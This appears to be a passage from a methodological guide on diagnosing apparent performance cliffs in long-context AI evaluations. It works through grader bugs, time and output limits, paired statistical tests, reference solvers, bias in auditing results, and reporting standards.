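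The most telling experiment changed how much the model had to remember without changing the length. Models trained on strings of up to 30 tokens had to find a short sequence in a longer string and give the tokens that followed it. When the sequence to look for came after the string, the model had to remember the whole string, and recurrent models did badly at lengths beyond their training. When the sequence came first, they needed to remember only the sequence and the tokens that followed it in the string, and their accuracy stayed perfect. Okpekpe and Orvieto's results suggest that better learning rates might have helped Mamba in the harder version, but a poor learning rate would not readily explain why moving the sequence mattered so much.

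These results concern purely recurrent models. The theorem doesn't cover a hybrid model if even one of its attention layers keeps a record of every token, because the model's memory then grows with the input.

For a purely recurrent model, the formula also suggests a test of whether a measured drop comes from the bound. Because the bound depends on bits rather than tokens, a model that has reached it should copy random strings of zeros and ones almost five times as long as random strings of letters, and doubling the number of bits in its state should double both lengths. If the drop occurs at the same number of tokens for both kinds of string, the model is failing for some other reason.

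## Diagnosing an apparent cliff step by step

An evaluator who finds a sharp drop in scores has to decide what to check first. Some checks take no extra compute, while others take more than the original sweep. The invented example below follows one cliff from the first chart to a result that could support a claim about the model.

### From 55 points to 15

A model answers questions about texts of four lengths, with fewer items at the longer ones.

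| Input length (tokens) | Items | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| 16,000 | 400 | 352 | 88% |
| 64,000 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 128,000 | 20 | 7 | 35% |

The last sample is small, but the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% Wilson interval for 7 out of 20 is 18% to 57%, while the interval at 64,000 tokens starts at 71%.

The evaluator reads the 13 failures at 128,000 tokens. Four runs timed out, three hit the output cap, and in two the model answered correctly but the grader rejected the answer. Only the remaining four contain a finished, wrong answer. At the shorter lengths, every failure is a finished, wrong answer.

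The evaluator fixes the grader and regrades all 920 stored outputs. The score at 128,000 tokens rises to 9 of 20 (45%), and the other scores stay the same. Accuracy on these 20 items is between 45% and 80%, depending on how many of the seven unfinished runs would have succeeded. The score at 64,000 tokens is 80%, so the results are now compatible with no decline between the two lengths.

The bounds are worth calculating only after the grader is fixed. *AgentEval* (2026) derives the same kind of bounds and notes that they require correct verdicts on the finished runs. With the faulty grader, the bounds would have been 35% to 70%, which seems to rule out 80%.

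Next, the evaluator reruns the seven unfinished items with more time and a higher output cap. Five answers are correct, which brings the total to 14 of 20 (70%). The Wilson interval is still wide, from 48% to 85%.

The evaluator tests each of 200 new items at 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, using irrelevant text as padding. The model gets 180 right at the short length and 150 at the long one, with 36 items going from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. McNemar's test gives p = 0.000003, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop in accuracy is about 9 to 21 percentage points.

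The 55-point cliff is now a 15-point decline. That decline is real for this model in this setup, but its cause could be the engine, the model's training or its architecture. It may also be gradual, since the score had already fallen to 80% at 64,000 tokens. Running the same 200 items at that length would show how gradual it is.

### The order of the checks

Reading through the failures, counting the graded runs and regrading stored outputs need no new answers from the model. In the example, rerunning seven long items takes about 0.9 million input tokens. The paired test takes about 26 million, compared with 17 million for the whole original sweep. Repeating the paired test on a second engine would take another 26 million, and training a matched model would take far more compute.

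Checks that need little time or compute can find serious faults. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* reports that finding four errors in two public leaderboards took only a few days and no model calls.

Starting with the expensive checks can also make a false result more convincing. If the evaluator had run the paired test with the old grader and limits, and the same share of runs had failed, the score at 128,000 tokens would again have been about 35%. The larger sample would have cut the margin of error to about 7 points, making the cliff look well established.

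| Check | New model runs | Result that suggests an evaluation fault | Result that suggests the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read failures at each length | None | Errors and cut-off answers become more common | Finished, wrong answers become more common |
| Count graded runs | None | The graded fraction falls where the score falls | The graded fraction stays near 100% |
| Regrade stored outputs | None | The drop shrinks under a grader checked by hand | The drop stays the same |
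| Lift time and output limits | Unfinished items | Runs finish with correct answers | Runs finish with wrong answers, or loop endlessly |
| Balance and pair the items | A few hundred items at two lengths | The drop disappears | Many items go from right to wrong when longer |
| Change the engine | The same items again | The drop disappears or moves | The same items fail on both engines |
| Change the model | The same items for each model | Unrelated models all drop at the same length | Only some models drop, or they drop at different lengths |

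Reading the model's outputs comes first because it often shows which other checks to run. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, the older model GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% with one prompt style and 26.5%, about chance level, with another. Biderman and colleagues read its outputs and found that it wasn't following the format the second style required. They say that if the second style had been standard, researchers could easily have blamed the training data and spent their time on the wrong problem.

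It helps to decide on the purpose of reading the logs before starting. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) makes this the first step, and one of its example purposes is checking whether the evaluation worked as intended.

Rerunning the seven unfinished items was fair because they had produced no answer, but rerunning the four that the model got wrong would give it a second chance only on items it had missed. Any randomness in its output could then raise the score but not lower it.

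The same mistake is possible when the evaluator changes the engine. If the evaluator reruns only the 36 items that the model failed at 128,000 tokens, the model will probably get some right by chance, and the evaluator may credit the new engine. The rerun should include all 200 items or a random sample of them.

Changing the model can expose a fault in the test. When unrelated models all fail at the same point, the cause may be a shared harness setting or broken test items, such as the River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. But the task may also become too hard for all of them at that point. The case for an architectural limit depends on how closely the models match in training and size.

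The evaluator should make one change at a time and apply it to every length and every model. If the grader and the output cap change together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. The evaluator can stop once no drop remains or the result is good enough for its purpose. Someone choosing a model for a product may only need to know that it loses 15 points in the setup the product will use.

### A solver with known answers

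Checking for faults one at a time can miss a fault that nobody thought of. A reference solver tests most of the pipeline at once. It is a program that takes the model's place and returns correct answers to the same requests. It should score 100% at every length, so any shortfall comes from the evaluation.

The solver should work out its answer from the prompt it receives. In the cup game, a short program can read the swaps and follow the balls. If the harness has cut out some of the swaps, this program will get the wrong answer, whereas a program that looked up the stored answer would still get it right, which would hide the fault. For questions about natural documents there may be no such program, and the evaluator then has to use stored answers and check the inputs separately.

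The solver's replies should also resemble the model's. A one-word reply will never hit an output cap, so the solver needs to write as much working as the model typically does at each length. It should also vary its wording, because a grader may accept "3" and reject "the third cup". Because no model runs, the solver does not test the inference engine, and a wrong position setting or chat template would go unnoticed.

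A second program should return useless answers, such as an empty answer or the same wrong one every time. It should score zero, or the chance level on a multiple-choice test. Without this check, a grader that accepts everything would appear to work perfectly.

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, used controls like these on the grader of TAU-bench, the customer-service benchmark that HAL also ran. The grader had to pass the reference solution and fail both a run that achieved nothing and a run that stated the right outputs without changing the database. Five other checks tested things such as whether grading altered the database and whether the order of grading affected the verdict.

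Chen planted faults in the grader to measure how well the checks worked. Chen tried each of 21 faulty versions on two parts of TAU-bench and on a small artificial benchmark, for 63 combinations. In 57 of them, the fault demonstrably changed the grader's behaviour. The checks caught 54 of those and flagged nothing in the version without planted faults.

All three misses involved the same fault, a grader that did not report its crashes. In a separate test, no check detected a grader that was too lenient with numbers. Chen wrote the faulty versions for this study, so 54 of 57 does not estimate how many unknown faults such checks would find. It is still good evidence that a few simple controls can catch many kinds of error.

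### A planted decline

The reference solver can show that the pipeline doesn't create a false drop. An evaluator also needs to know that the test would detect a real one, and can check this by making the solver answer a set share of items wrongly. If it gets 10% wrong at 4,000 tokens and 25% wrong at 128,000, the harness should report scores close to 90% and 75%.

The planted wrong answers should be plausible mistakes. Most graders will reject "banana" as the position of a ball, but a loose one might accept "cup 30" when the answer is cup 3. If the harness reports 85% at 128,000 tokens instead of the expected 75%, the grader is probably accepting some of the planted errors.

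Because the solver needs no model calls, the evaluator can repeat this hundreds of times with different random errors and count how often the statistical test detects the decline. With the example's original sample of 20 items and a true accuracy of 75%, the Wilson interval would exclude 90% only about 59% of the time. The paired test with 200 items would detect the decline more than 99% of the time, assuming that items change between right and wrong at the rates in the example. The evaluator should also run a version with 10% errors at both lengths, which should cause a false alarm at most about 5% of the time.

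Planting a decline in the real model's inputs tests the parts that the solver skips. The evaluator can delete the passage containing the answer from a random 20% of the long inputs. If the model normally gets 75% right and can't answer without the passage, its score should fall to about 60%. If the score barely moves, the model may already know or be able to guess the answers. The test would then be a poor measure of how well the model reads long texts, even if the original curve was flat.

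### Looking for bugs only when a result disappoints

A flat line at 90% usually raises less suspicion than a 55-point drop, but it may also be wrong. If evaluators look for faults only when a score seems too low, they will correct the errors that lower scores and leave the errors that raise them. Published scores will then be too high on average, even if everyone involved is honest. Someone who expects an architecture to fail may make the opposite mistake and accept a cliff without checking it.

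*Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) describes how researchers who test computer systems readily accept an experiment that confirms their hypothesis but inspect every step of one that contradicts it. The paper recommends the same scrutiny for both.

*There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) reports a randomised experiment that tested the habit. Applicants for research jobs at the World Bank analysed data from an invented education programme. The data file used 99 for missing test scores, as its documentation explained, and applicants who overlooked this got a false effect. For a random half, the error made the programme appear to help, as earlier studies had led them to expect, while for the other half it made the programme appear to do harm.

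Only 7.8% of applicants noticed the error when the first result was the expected one. An unexpected result raised the detection rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, or about 18% in relative terms, but the evidence for this difference is borderline (p = 0.051). Ferman and Finamor's preplanned analysis gave a smaller difference that was far from significant, and they added the more precise analysis after seeing the data. About nine in ten applicants missed the error even when the result was unexpected, so an unexpected result is a weak safeguard.

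Evaluation errors can inflate scores by a large margin. In Chen's experiments, TAU-bench's grader replaced the agent's database with the correct final state and never restored it. Chen's harness graded each session again after it had ended, and so compared the correct state with itself. Even an agent that did nothing would probably have passed this check. Of 4,320 runs, 4,194 passed, but only 2,883 passed when Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first.

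Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, had one model write tests for programs containing deliberate defects, then had a second model write more tests to catch the remaining defects. Otterson hypothesized that a second model from a different company would catch more of them than one from the same company. The first analysis strongly supported this hypothesis. The different company's model caught 217 defects that the same company's model missed, and it caught every defect that the same company's model caught (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶).

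The harness had capped one company's model at 16,000 output tokens and set no cap for the other. The capped model wrote long replies, and the harness rejected the cut-off ones with notes that didn't mention the cap. After a correction, the count was 5 to 0 (p = 0.0625). Most of the original difference, 185 defects, came from one program that dropped out because its reruns kept failing. The corrected result is therefore inconclusive and doesn't show that the two models are equally good.

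Otterson had set the hypotheses and the statistical test before the experiment, and automatic checks had caught other faults but missed this one. A reviewer found it by reading the finished analysis and asking why those particular replies had failed. Setting rules in advance limits what researchers can choose after seeing the results, but someone still has to look for faults.

The remedy is to audit both successes and failures, at every length and for every model, under rules the evaluator writes before seeing the scores. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, also argue for reading logs whatever the score, because shortcuts and faults in a benchmark can raise or lower scores. In the worked example, the evaluator read only failures. If 5% of the 360 passes at 4,000 tokens were wrong answers the grader had accepted, true accuracy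 there would be 85.5%, and part of the apparent decline would be false.

The rules should set how many passes and failures to read at each length, which comparison counts as the main result, and what justifies a rerun. Otterson's rules are a useful model. A run with a valid result never gets another attempt. In the second experiment, a crashed run got one more attempt and counted as missing if that failed too. The software would not start if the protocol file differed from the version on record, and a separate log listed every departure from the plan.

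Without such rules, an evaluator can try several harnesses or settings and report the one that gives the preferred curve. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) include this among 44 practices that can distort results in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*. They recommend registering analyses in advance, which they consider easier for evaluations than for model design, which is less predictable. Preregistration is only beginning to appear in machine learning, according to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026).

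### The minimum record for a curve

A published curve needs a short table beside it. For the first run of the worked example, the table would look like this.

| Input length (tokens) | Attempts | Timed out | Hit the cap | Graded | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% |
| 16,000 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 352 | 84% to 91% |
| 64,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
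| 128,000 | 20 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 7 | 18% to 57% |

The last row of the table shows that a third of the runs had no graded answer. The interval counts those runs as wrong, so the report should also give the bounds for missing results. The table doesn't show the two correct answers that the grader rejected, so a reader needs the outputs to find them.

The evaluator also has to describe the setup. Verma recommends recording the exact versions of the model, its tokenizer and its chat template, along with the identifiers of the test items. The evaluator should also record the engine and its version, the numerical precision, the hardware, the output cap, the reasoning mode and the randomness settings. The description should include which extractor and grader produced the scores, which runs the evaluator excluded, and how they calculated the error bars. For a sweep, it should also include the time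 limit, the context window and any setting that changed between lengths.

Verma advises creating this record before the run starts, because a record reconstructed later can omit the setting that changed the score. He also suggests using software that rejects a run if a field is missing or if the model version is a label such as "main", which can refer to different versions over time. The record lets someone repeat the run under the same conditions, though the generated text may still differ.

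Biderman and colleagues call for publishing the exact evaluation code, or the full prompts if the code can't be released. The most useful addition is a file with one line per run, giving the item, the input length, the number of tokens received and generated, the reason the run stopped, the full output, the extracted answer and the verdict. For the example sweep, the file would have 920 lines. Readers could use it to regrade the answers, calculate the bounds, and compare matching items across lengths. If a licence forbids publishing the texts, the item identifiers and verdicts still allow some of these checks.

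A dataset should include a list of its known errors, as *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* recommends, because a notice on a web page won't reach someone who has already downloaded the files. When the grader changes, the evaluator should publish the scores from before and after the change, along with a list of the verdicts that changed.
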